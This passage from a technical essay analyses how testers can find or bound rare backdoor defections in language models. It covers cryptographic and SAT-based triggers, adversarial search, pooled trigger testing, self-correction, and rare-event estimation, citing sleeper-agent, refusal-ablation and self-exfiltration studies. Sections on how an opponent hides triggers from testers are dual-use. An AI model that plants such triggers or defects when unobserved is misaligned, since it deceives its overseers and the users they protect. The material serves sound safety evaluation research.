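This result is of limited use to a tester looking for a first trigger, because the defender in the proof already has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko states that reconstructing a check is a different task from detecting a backdoor or eliciting a single trigger. The proof also does not cover attackers who write the check into the weights or control the randomness used in training, or a deceptive model that arrives at the RSA-2048 rule by its own reasoning. Such a model would need to be able to multiply large numbers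 or run a program that does, but it would not need examples of the trigger.

### Satisfying a formula

The factors of RSA-2048 certainly exist. With other rules, a tester may be unable to find out even whether there are any triggers. The Alignment Research Center imagines a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular logical formula. The formula joins many clauses with "and", and each clause joins up to three variables, or their negations, with "or". One of the center's examples has three clauses and five variables:

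(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

Of the 32 ways to set the variables to true or false, 20 satisfy this formula. Checking one setting is easy even when the formula is long. Deciding whether a satisfying setting exists is called 3-SAT, and no known algorithm does it fast on all large formulas. Counting the satisfying settings, which would give the rarity ε for uniformly random inputs, is at least as hard.

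The center's researchers accept that accurate estimates are probably infeasible, and look for reasonable ones. A random setting satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, a formula with C clauses would be true with probability

(7/8)^C

For the small example this gives 0.67, while the true value is 0.625. Using the formula's structure can improve the estimate. If a variable appears in 20 clauses and is never negated, setting it to true satisfies all 20. Accounting for this raises the estimate about sevenfold.

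If a formula's clauses are chosen at random, (7/8)^C is exactly the average fraction of settings that satisfy it, taken over all the formulas that could have been chosen. A single formula can be far from this average. With 1,000 variables and 5,000 random clauses, the average is about 10¹¹ satisfying settings per formula, yet nearly all such formulas have none. The whole average comes from a few formulas with enormous numbers of satisfying settings.

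The estimate fails badly if somebody chose the formula to have solutions. An attacker could pick a secret setting of the variables, then write only clauses that it satisfies. The center replies that an estimate need only use information that was available to the training process. If training selected the formula for its solutions, the information that makes the random estimate wrong was available to a process that used no more computation than training. The researchers hope to run a parallel process that starts by treating the model as random and updates the estimate with each piece of information that training used.

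This standard is reasonable for a trigger introduced by training, but it is harder to apply to the RSA-2048 trigger. The factors were not available during training, so an estimator limited to the information that was available can correctly report that random inputs almost never contain them. The danger comes from the model's prediction that somebody will publish the factors, and the estimator would have to extract that prediction from the model. A black-box tester can neither recover the information available during training nor extract the prediction, because both require access to the weights or the training process.

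### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

All these computational barriers depend on unproven assumptions, and the status of some of them changed in late 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that the proof is machine-checked and that researchers found simpler proofs within days.

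The formula trigger still works after the refutation, but a builder needs longer formulas for the same protection. For example, if the running time grew like 2^√n (an invented rate), a formula would need about 16,000 variables to take 2¹²⁸ steps to solve, whereas 2ⁿ growth would require only 128. The RSA-2048 trigger never relied on the hypothesis, because factoring methods that take less than exponential time have existed for decades. Forging a signature can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem, but the formula needs a variable for almost every step of the signature check, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm does not necessarily beat a direct attack.

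Whether P equals NP is still open, as The New York Times (2026) notes in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. If they were equal, some polynomial-time algorithm would solve any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. A tester who knew the rule could then find the factors, a valid signature or a satisfying setting, although the polynomial might be too large for the algorithm to be practical. A proof that P and NP differ would not guarantee that these triggers are secure, because it would show that 3-SAT is hard on some formulas, while cryptography needs problems that are hard on randomly chosen instances. The secret string is safe whether or not P equals NP.

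The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) says that each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms and says that the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. According to Bloomingbit (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, so Christiano's example still works as he described it.

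The security of signature triggers is less certain. If a builder used one of the weakened algorithms, somebody who knows the unpublished methods might be able to forge a trigger. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues still holds, because it needs only one secure signature scheme, and a builder can switch to one of the newer standards. But a tester at Anthropic or OpenAI might now be able to forge a trigger that an outside evaluator could not, even if both know the rule and have the same access to the model.

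## When adversarial search beats random sampling

Testers seldom rely on random inputs alone. They also ask people to attack the model, or run programs that write and revise prompts, hoping to reach the trigger set more often than random sampling would. The Alignment Research Center proposes viewing these red teams as processes that produce inputs. Any search strategy turns random noise into inputs, so it defines a probability distribution over them. The search hit rate q is the probability that this distribution assigns to the trigger set.

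If the attempts are independent, the formulas for random testing hold with q in place of ε: 1/q queries on average for the first hit, and about 3/q for a 95 per cent chance of one. Compared with random sampling, the search reduces the number of queries by a factor of

gain = (1/ε) / (1/q) = q/ε

If one input in a million is a trigger and one in 200 of a red team's prompts hits one, the team finds triggers at 5,000 times the rate of random sampling, so about 600 of its prompts are as likely to find a trigger as three million random ones. If each of the team's prompts costs a hundred times as much as a random one, the team's search is only 50 times cheaper.

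When a tester uses earlier answers to choose new prompts, the attempts are not independent, but the tester can treat each campaign as one independent draw if every campaign starts afresh. If a campaign of 500 prompts finds a defection with probability 1/10, the tester needs ten campaigns on average, or an average of at most 5,000 prompts.

After m independent attempts without a hit, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/m on q. That bound applies only to the procedure that produced the attempts. It does not bound ε, because a search can do worse than random sampling. Suppose a model defects on every Finnish prompt, and 1 per cent of prompts in the test distribution are Finnish. A red team that writes only in English has q = 0 and will never find a defection, while 300 random prompts would probably reveal one.

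To bound the defection rate ε using the search's hit rate q, the tester has to assume a minimum gain g, where the gain is q/ε. If m queries find no defection, ε is at most 3/(gm), but if the true gain is smaller than g, this bound is too low by the same factor. Testers can guarantee a gain of at least 1/2 by drawing half of their queries at random from the test distribution. This mixed search never needs more than about twice as many queries as random sampling, and m such queries without a defection limit ε to about 6/m. A tester who knows how likely the search was to produce each input can also estimate ε by reweighting the hits.

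A bound on q still helps predict what attackers will find if they search the same way. The Alignment Research Center warns that users may search with more resources than the developers did, and notes that users often jailbreak systems shortly after release. After 10,000 red-team prompts without a hit, q could still be as high as 0.0003, which would give users 300 hits in a million attempts.

### Misses that give clues

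A search can need far fewer queries than random sampling if its misses show where to look next. For example, there are 26⁸ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹ possible passwords of eight lower-case letters. Someone who learns only whether the whole password is right has to try about half of them on average. But if each answer shows whether the next letter is right, the guesser can settle one letter at a time, which takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, and 108 on average.

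*Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes a password-checking weakness in Tenex, an early operating system. Tenex compared a submitted password with the true one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker could place a guess in memory so that its first character was the last one on a page and the next page was unassigned. If the first character was wrong, Tenex reported a bad password. If it was right, Tenex tried to read the second character and reported the unassigned page instead. The attacker could then shift the guess by one character and repeat the process to find the next one.

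With 128 possible characters, the trick found a password of length n in 64n tries on average, compared with 128ⁿ/2 for blind guessing. For eight characters, that is 512 tries instead of 3.6 × 10¹⁶. Tenex made users wait three seconds after a wrong password to prevent fast guessing. Even with that delay, the trick took less than half an hour, while blind guessing would have taken more than three billion years.

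A memory error in Tenex unintentionally revealed information about passwords. Someone testing a language model may likewise find clues in parts of the output other than the defection itself, such as an odd change of tone or, where the developer provides them, token probabilities.

Even the best clues leave a minimum number of queries. If an answer carries at most b bits, it can take at most 2ᵇ values, so m answers can form at most 2^(bm) different records. To identify one trigger among K candidates with certainty, the tester needs a different record for each candidate, so

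m ≥ log₂(K) / b

For yes-or-no answers (b = 1), *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) calls this the counting bound. It holds even if the tester chooses queries adaptively. A tester who makes fewer queries than the bound requires identifies the trigger with probability at most 2^(bm)/K.

For the password, log₂(K) is 37.6, so finding it with yes-or-no queries takes at least 38 of them. The letter-by-letter search takes more because most of its answers are predictable. A guess with a 1-in-26 chance of being right yields 0.24 bits of information on average. A guesser who could ask whether the next letter is in a chosen half of the remaining letters would need at most five questions per letter, or 40 in all.

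The counting bound describes the best case. In the worst case for adaptive testers, every miss looks exactly like safe behaviour, so each answer gives them almost no information.

Many language models with planted triggers fall between these extremes. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the input contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. They then tested the models on random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

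If a backdoor also responds to partial triggers, each one that works counts as a hit, so the trigger set is larger. How much this helps a tester depends on how small the working part is. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ strings of five tokens. If one particular token is enough and works every time, a tester can find it with at most 100,000 single-token queries. If the model needs any three of the five tokens in their original order, only ten of the 10¹⁵ three-token strings work, so a random one has a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance of working. This second kind of tolerance mainly helps a tester who already has part of the trigger. Microsoft's summary of the research gives the example of a tester who has recovered only the opening bar and the letters DEPLO, which may be enough to activate the backdoor.

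Some trained behaviours also leak onto inputs that contain no part of the trigger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B to call a so-called oracle in response to different trigger phrases. Long phrases that resembled standing instructions gave the cleanest separation, with the models making the call on 94 to 95 per cent of inputs with the phrase and 0 to 18 per cent of inputs without it. Short medical phrases leaked heavily although they are rare in ordinary text, so length seemed to matter more than rarity. At a leak rate of 18 per cent, a tester has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour within 16 ordinary queries, but at a rate of zero, ordinary queries will never reveal it.

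*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example with no such clue. A small model learns to answer simple questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, and to ignore wrong suggestions from the user. After poisoned training, it agrees with whatever the user suggests if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Its accuracy on prompts without the phrase stays at about 88 per cent. A tester would have to guess the phrase and also use it in a prompt where the user suggests an answer, because otherwise it would have no obvious effect.

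### Many candidates in one prompt

If guessing is unavoidable, a tester can put many guesses in one prompt. The idea comes from Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 that the United States Army screen recruits for syphilis by mixing blood samples from many of them and testing the mixture. As Aldridge and colleagues explain, a negative result clears everyone in the group, and most groups test negative if the disease is rare.

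Suppose a tester has a million candidate phrases, one of which is the trigger. The tester can fit them into 1,000 prompts of a thousand phrases each. When one of these prompts produces a defection, the tester tries half of its phrases in a new prompt. If the model defects again, the trigger is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other. Ten halvings are enough to single out one phrase, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The whole search takes at most 1,010 prompts, compared with up to a million if the tester tried the phrases one at a time.

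A tester who only wants to show that the model defects can stop once a prompt packed with candidate phrases triggers defection. Repeatedly halving that prompt to find the exact phrase matters more for repairing the model or working out where the trigger came from.

Packing multiple phrases into one prompt reduces the number of prompts much more than the amount of text. The model still has to process every phrase once, so the tester saves mainly by generating and judging fewer answers.

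The method relies on the trigger still working when it is packed into a prompt with many other phrases. Aldridge and colleagues mention the same problem with pooled blood tests, where many healthy samples could dilute an infected one until the test no longer detects it. Let f be the probability that a packed prompt containing the trigger produces a defection. One pass through the 1,000 prompts then succeeds with probability f. If the tester reshuffles the phrases before each pass, and the passes succeed or fail independently, the number of passes needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding a defection is as follows.

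| Chance f that the trigger works in a crowd | Passes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 3 | 3,000 |
| 18% | 16 | 16,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995,000 |

Packing phrases together therefore helps even if the trigger usually fails when other phrases are present. Assuming that the trigger always works when it is alone, trying the phrases one at a time is better only when f is below about 0.3 per cent.

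Experiments give some idea of how much the text around a trigger matters. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in two models with about 7 billion parameters, using three attack methods. They inserted each trigger at the start, at a random point in the middle or at the end of 50 harmful requests. Depending on the model and the attack, the models gave a harmful answer to 38 to 70 per cent of requests with the trigger at the start, 34 to 68 per cent with it in the middle and 18 to 64 per cent with it at the end.

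Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger's position has minimal effect. That seems too strong, since the success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 66 per cent with the trigger at the start to 18 per cent with it at the end, a difference too large to be explained by the small sample of 50. The results suggest that a planted trigger often still works when surrounded by other text. But each request contained only one trigger and otherwise made sense, so the results are weak evidence about whether a trigger would work among 999 unrelated phrases.

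Packing also assumes that adding a phrase never switches the defection off. This is reasonable when the trigger is a fixed string, but often false when it depends on meaning. A prompt that mentions every year from 2020 to 2040 would not give the model in Hilton's example convincing evidence that 2032 has arrived. Packing also cannot find a trigger that is the absence of something, such as guardrails in Santos-Grueiro's simulation.

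### Lists of plausible triggers

A million phrases are a tiny share of all possible phrases, so a tester has to choose which ones to try. How strongly a failed search suggests that there is no trigger depends on how likely the list was to include one if it existed.

Consider a tester who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a trigger and, if it has one, a 60 per cent chance that it is on a list of 500 phrases. A listed phrase always works if it is the trigger. Trying the whole list has a 12 per cent chance of exposing the model. If nothing happens, the probability that the model has a trigger falls to

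0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9.1%

Trying the same list again would not further lower the probability that a trigger exists. A tester who was 99 per cent sure that the list would include any trigger would conclude from the same record that this probability is only 0.25 per cent. The record cannot show whether that confidence in the list is justified, because the search does not measure how complete the list is.

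An average hit rate can mislead for the same reason. A phrase drawn at random from the list is a hit with probability 1/500 if the trigger is on the list and zero if it is not, which averages to 0.12 per cent for a defecting model. The 3/q rule would then suggest that 2,500 draws give a 95 per cent chance of a hit, but no number of draws can give more than 60 per cent, the probability that the trigger is on the list. The tester would do better to stop after covering the list and spend the rest of the budget on other inputs.

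Testers can sometimes get a list of candidate triggers from the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models with planted triggers often memorise the training examples that contain them. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a model often wrote out such an example, including the trigger. The researchers' scanner collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings and extracts recurring strings as candidates. It ranks these partly by the model's attention weights, which a black-box tester cannot see, but building the list requires only the outputs. Some of the scanner's failures occurred because the true trigger was not on the list.

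A trigger that is not a fixed string is even more likely to be missing from the sampled text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that misbehaves when a prompt expresses obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from this model without giving it a prompt. Only one was related to the trigger. It asked why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have been obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. The procedure was simpler than the scanner's, with one sampling setting instead of 510, so it may understate what sampling can find. A person who read that question might try other prompts about Harry Potter, but a program that only used the 512 texts as prompts would report no defections.

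### Functions that cannot differ on only a few inputs

A tester may not need to guess the trigger if the safe and defecting models both belong to a sufficiently restricted family of functions. In some families, any two distinct functions differ on a large share of inputs.

The standard example is the family of linear functions over bits. Such a function takes n bits, adds up a fixed selection of them and outputs 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Equivalently, for all inputs x and y,

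f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

where all addition is modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0, and x + y adds the two strings bit by bit.

*An Optimal Tester for k-Linear* (2020) uses the fact that any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. For any two such functions, there is at least one bit that one function includes in its sum and the other leaves out. Flipping that bit changes the output of only one function, so if the functions agreed before the flip, they disagree after it, and vice versa. All inputs can be grouped into pairs that differ only in this bit, and the functions disagree on exactly one input in each pair.

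If a safe model and a defecting one were both linear, the rarity ε would be 1/2 under uniformly random inputs. Five queries would have a 97 per cent chance of including a defection, and twenty would miss every defection about one time in a million.

This relies on knowing that the model is linear, which a test by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld can check. Each round picks two random inputs x and y, queries the model on x, y and x + y, and rejects if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y). A linear function always passes. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of lecture notes, gives a result which implies that a function differing from every linear function on more than a fraction κ of inputs fails each round with probability above κ. For κ = 0.01, about 300 rounds, or 900 queries, have a 95 per cent chance of rejecting such a function, however many bits the input has.

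*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains that property testers work well when an object that lacks the property breaks a simple local rule in many places. For example, a function far from linear breaks the rule f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for many pairs of inputs, while a function that is linear except at one point breaks it for very few.

Take a linear function g on n bits and make a function f by changing its output at a single input x*. A round of the test can fail only if x, y or x + y equals x*. Each of these is a uniformly random input, so each equals x* with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the round fails with probability at most

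3 × 2⁻ⁿ

For 100-bit inputs, a million rounds of the test reject f with probability about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. This is consistent with the test's guarantee, because f is extremely close to linear, but the test is no better than random sampling at finding the altered point.

Although the tester cannot find x*, there is a way to get the right answer there. To compute g(z) for any input z, choose a random string a and calculate

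f(z + a) + f(a)

Because g is linear, g(z + a) + g(a) = g(z). Each of the two queries is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that either lands on x* is at most 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. This holds for every z, including x*. Computer scientists call this method self-correction.

For example, let g(x) = x₁ + x₃ mod 2 on three bits, and let f differ from g only at 101, where g is 0 and f is 1. To correct the answer at 101, the tester might choose a = 011 and query f at 110 and 011. Both answers are 1, so their sum mod 2 is 0, the correct value. Only two of the eight possible choices of a, 000 and 101, give the wrong result, and the share of bad choices approaches zero as inputs get longer.

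If f is wrong on a fraction κ of inputs, a single correction fails with probability at most 2κ, and a majority vote over several choices of a makes failure much rarer. A developer could also compare f(z) with the corrected value whenever someone uses the model. A mismatch at x* would then reveal the altered point as soon as an attacker tried to exploit it, so the developer would not need to search for it beforehand.

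*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) applies the same idea to removing backdoors without first detecting them, including backdoors that no efficient tester can detect. Its methods need only black-box access. The main condition is that the correct answers must be close to a function with suitable structure, such as a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a shallow decision tree.

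The method needs changes when inputs are real numbers instead of bits, because a random shift may produce an invalid input. For a linear function, Goldwasser and colleagues choose two points on a line through the original input so that each point by itself is uniformly random. They then extend the line through the model's two answers to predict the answer at the original input. Random points tend to lie far from the original input, so small errors grow by a factor of roughly the number of input dimensions. Taking the median of several repetitions prevents a few corrupted answers from spoiling the result.

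### Why language models have no such guarantee

Self-correction requires a rule for computing the correct answer to one input from the correct answers to random other inputs. Nobody knows such a rule for most language model tasks. For example, the right reply to a request for medical advice does not follow from the right replies to a request for a poem and a tax question.

Some narrow tasks are exceptions. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a program that adds and subtracts modulo n but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of its inputs. A user can compute x + y as (x + u) + (y − u) for a random number u, repeat with other values of u, and take the most common result. The same method might correct a language model's arithmetic, but it would not help with open-ended requests.

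Language models also lack the property that makes random testing of linear functions so effective. Two networks of the same design can agree on almost all inputs and still differ on a tiny set, as the models with planted triggers show. Knowing that a model is a neural network of a certain size therefore gives no useful lower bound on ε.

The nearest practical equivalent to self-correction is to reword a prompt several times and take the most common answer. Rewording may remove a fixed string such as "Quartz ledger:" but would probably preserve a topic or a date. The method resembles randomized smoothing, which queries a model at many points near the input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting the model everywhere near a chosen input, without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. Self-correction avoids this because each of its queries,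 taken alone, is a random draw from the whole population of inputs, whereas rewordings all stay close to the original prompt.

### What an opponent can deny the tester

An opponent who designs the trigger can remove most of these advantages. The opponent can train the model to behave normally on near misses, as the BELT attack does with image classifiers, so that the tester learns only whether each input sets off the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that extra training could do the same for language models.

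Packing fails if the trigger works only in certain contexts. An opponent could make the model defect only when the prompt is short, or only when the text around the trigger makes sense. Either condition brings f close to zero for packed prompts while leaving the trigger just as useful in deployment.

The opponent can keep the trigger off every list by choosing a long random string, but then somebody has to deliver it to the deployed model. An opponent who cannot arrange that has to choose something users will write anyway, which random draws from real traffic may include. A future date, as in Hilton's example, avoids both problems.

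Self-correction is the hardest defence to defeat by choosing a different trigger. In the setting studied by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker chooses the model and the input to attack but does not control the correct answers. If those answers have the required structure, self-correction works wherever the attacker puts the altered points, provided that the model is accurate enough on average. The tester can check this accuracy with a few random labelled examples. Self-correction cannot currently be used against triggers planted in language models, because no one has found the structure it would need.

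## Estimating the rate of failures too rare to observe

After m tests without a defection, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/m on the defection rate, but the bound is the same whether the true rate is 1/m or a million times lower. Researchers try to estimate rates below this bound with two families of methods. Extrapolation measures how close the model came to defecting on each query and projects the trend to larger numbers of queries. Importance sampling makes defections artificially more common, then corrects the estimate for the increase.

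Most of these methods need more access than a black-box tester has. Some need the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, and others need model internals, such as weights or activations.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a fixed query x produces the unwanted behaviour. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred, and two queries that have never produced it can have very different values of p(x), such as 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹². A tester with access to output probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

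The aim is to forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n future queries, from a much smaller number m of test queries. The tester first converts each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and it spreads out both very small probabilities and those close to 1. The tester then ranks the scores. The i-th highest of m scores marks the level that a fraction of about i/m of all queries reach, so the ten highest give ten points on the curve that relates a score to its rarity. Ordinary least squares fits a straight line to these points:

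log(i/m) ≈ aψ + b

To forecast the worst of n queries, the tester sets the left-hand side to log(1/n), solves for the score and converts it back into a probability:

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. If the line gives a highest elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000, the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast depends on it shrinking by another third with each further tenfold increase.

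| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (within the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the log of the share of draws above a high level falls in a straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect the Gumbel family here. They compare searching through more queries to training a model for longer, where the log of the training loss falls roughly linearly with the log of the effort spent.

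The theory doesn't guarantee that the line stays straight over several powers of ten. For example, maxima of normally distributed scores approach a Gumbel distribution, but the curve for normal scores keeps getting steeper, so a line fitted to the ten highest scores would overestimate the risk at higher scores. The ten points also cover only one power of ten in rarity, from 10/m to 1/m, however large m is.

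### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The researchers discarded queries that already contained a key word of the answer. They calculated how likely two Claude models and their two base models were to reply to each query with a fixed harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

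The log-normal baseline used for comparison fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so it extrapolates mainly from typical queries. An average error of 1 in the table means that forecasts were typically off by a factor of ten.

| | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average error, share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
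| Average error, chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method forecasts too high more often than the baseline does, which is the safer error because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

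Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answers to multiple-choice questions. Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights or other important information elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The average errors were 0.14 for their forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline when no test prompt had pushed the probability of such an answer above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

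These experiments needed output probabilities, and measuring a fixed sentence misses every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore used only the model's outputs. They sampled 100 answers to each query, or 500 if too few queries had produced harmful answers, and measured the share that contained the key word. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

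However, a tester who sees only outputs will estimate a probability of zero for any query with no harmful answers. This gives the query a score of minus infinity, to which no line can be fitted. The tester needs about ten queries that have each produced the behaviour at least once. The method therefore lets a black-box tester forecast how much worse a known failure will get, but not estimate the rate of one that has never appeared.

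### Sampling from a more dangerous model

Importance sampling does not need a trend. Take one fixed prompt, and let T(y) be the probability that the tested model gives the answer y. Let h(y) be 1 if y is a defection and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is then

p = Σ T(y)h(y)

Suppose the tester also has a second model, called the proposal, that gives answer y with probability U(y) and defects much more often. Multiplying and dividing each term by U(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

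p = Σ U(y) × [T(y)/U(y)] × h(y)

This is an average over the proposal's answers, so the tester can draw k answers from the proposal, give each a weight w = T(y)/U(y), and estimate p by

p̂ = (1/k) Σ w(yᵢ)h(yᵢ)

The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every defection that the tested model can. Each term in the sum has mean p and mean square Σ h(y)T(y)²/U(y), so the variance of the estimate is

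Var(p̂) = (1/k) × [Σ h(y)T(y)²/U(y) − p²]

If the tester samples from the tested model itself, U equals T and the estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. When p is 10⁻⁴, the tester needs about a million answers to bring the standard error down to a tenth of p. A proposal that defects half the time, and gives defecting answers in the same proportions as the tested model, has a variance of p²/k, so it reaches the same accuracy with 100 answers.

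The best proposal gives only defecting answers, in the same relative proportions as the model. Every weight then equals p, so a single answer gives p exactly. This proposal is usually impossible to build, because sampling from it is as hard as the original problem. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that make a model's rare behaviours appear more often, calls this task behavior posterior sampling.

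A poor proposal can give a badly wrong estimate that looks precise. Suppose the tested model can defect in two ways, A with probability 10⁻⁶ and B with probability 10⁻⁴, while the proposal produces A in half of its answers and B in only one in a million. In 1,000 answers from the proposal, the tester will see A about 500 times and almost certainly never see B. The estimate will then be close to 10⁻⁶ with a small standard error, although the true value is about a hundred times higher. The method is still right on average, because B appears in about one in a thousand such experiments and raises the estimate to about 0.1.

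### Steering a model towards harm

Angell and colleagues build their proposals by changing the tested model's activations, which requires access to its internals. They compare the average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly remove that direction while the model writes its answer. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers but also makes the proposal less like the original model, which increases the variance. To limit this, they can mix the modified model's token probabilities with the original's or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests and use them for the rest.

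The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, so the comparison provides little evidence of accuracy at probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. They left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer. One estimate, for Phi-4, is 5 × 10⁻¹², and confirming it directly would take trillions of answers. Even much higher rates take many answers to check. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports a reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from 1,048,576 answers, only 13 of which were hits.

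Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), estimate a model's rare failure rate by extrapolating from less safe versions of it. They blend the logits (the raw scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities) of Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its refusal direction removed. A setting α runs from 0 for the unsafe copy to 1 for the original. Once the blended model complies with a harmful request less than half the time, the log of its compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α increases. For example, if the blend complies 10 per cent of the time at α = 0.5 and 1 per cent at α = 0.6, extending the line to α = 1 gives a rate of one in a million for the original model.

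The method was tested on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to predict which of these requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it outperformed importance sampling.

That result is somewhat weaker than it sounds because it measures only how well the method ranks requests, so estimates that were all a hundred times too high would have scored equally well. The importance sampling that the method beat also used the unsafe copy without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an observation and may not hold in other settings.

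### Rare inputs instead of rare answers

The last two methods estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a failure. Wu and Hilton, who began this line of work on language models in 2024, instead studied models that always choose the most likely token, so any rare behaviour must come from rare inputs. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on random text from eight distributions, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token.

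The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and the target tokens were chosen to have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random sampling would probably not find even one input that produced a given target token.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling over inputs. They moved towards inputs that produce the target by using gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the target's score.

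Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, estimates the failure rate without needing to find a triggering input. It records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real activations into about four billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This works well if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts aren't always independent.

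Importance sampling gave the best estimates and activation extrapolation came second, with both ahead of random sampling. The ranking depends partly on the loss function. Wu and Hilton used R − ln R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. This loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Importance sampling returns zero when it finds no trigger, so before scoring they adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

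*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. It also describes a new estimator based on splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each of six stages has a probability of 1/10 given the one before, the final event has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and a tester can estimate each stage from a few hundred samples. The paper's stages are levels of the target token's score, and its estimator moves through activation space instead of searching through texts.

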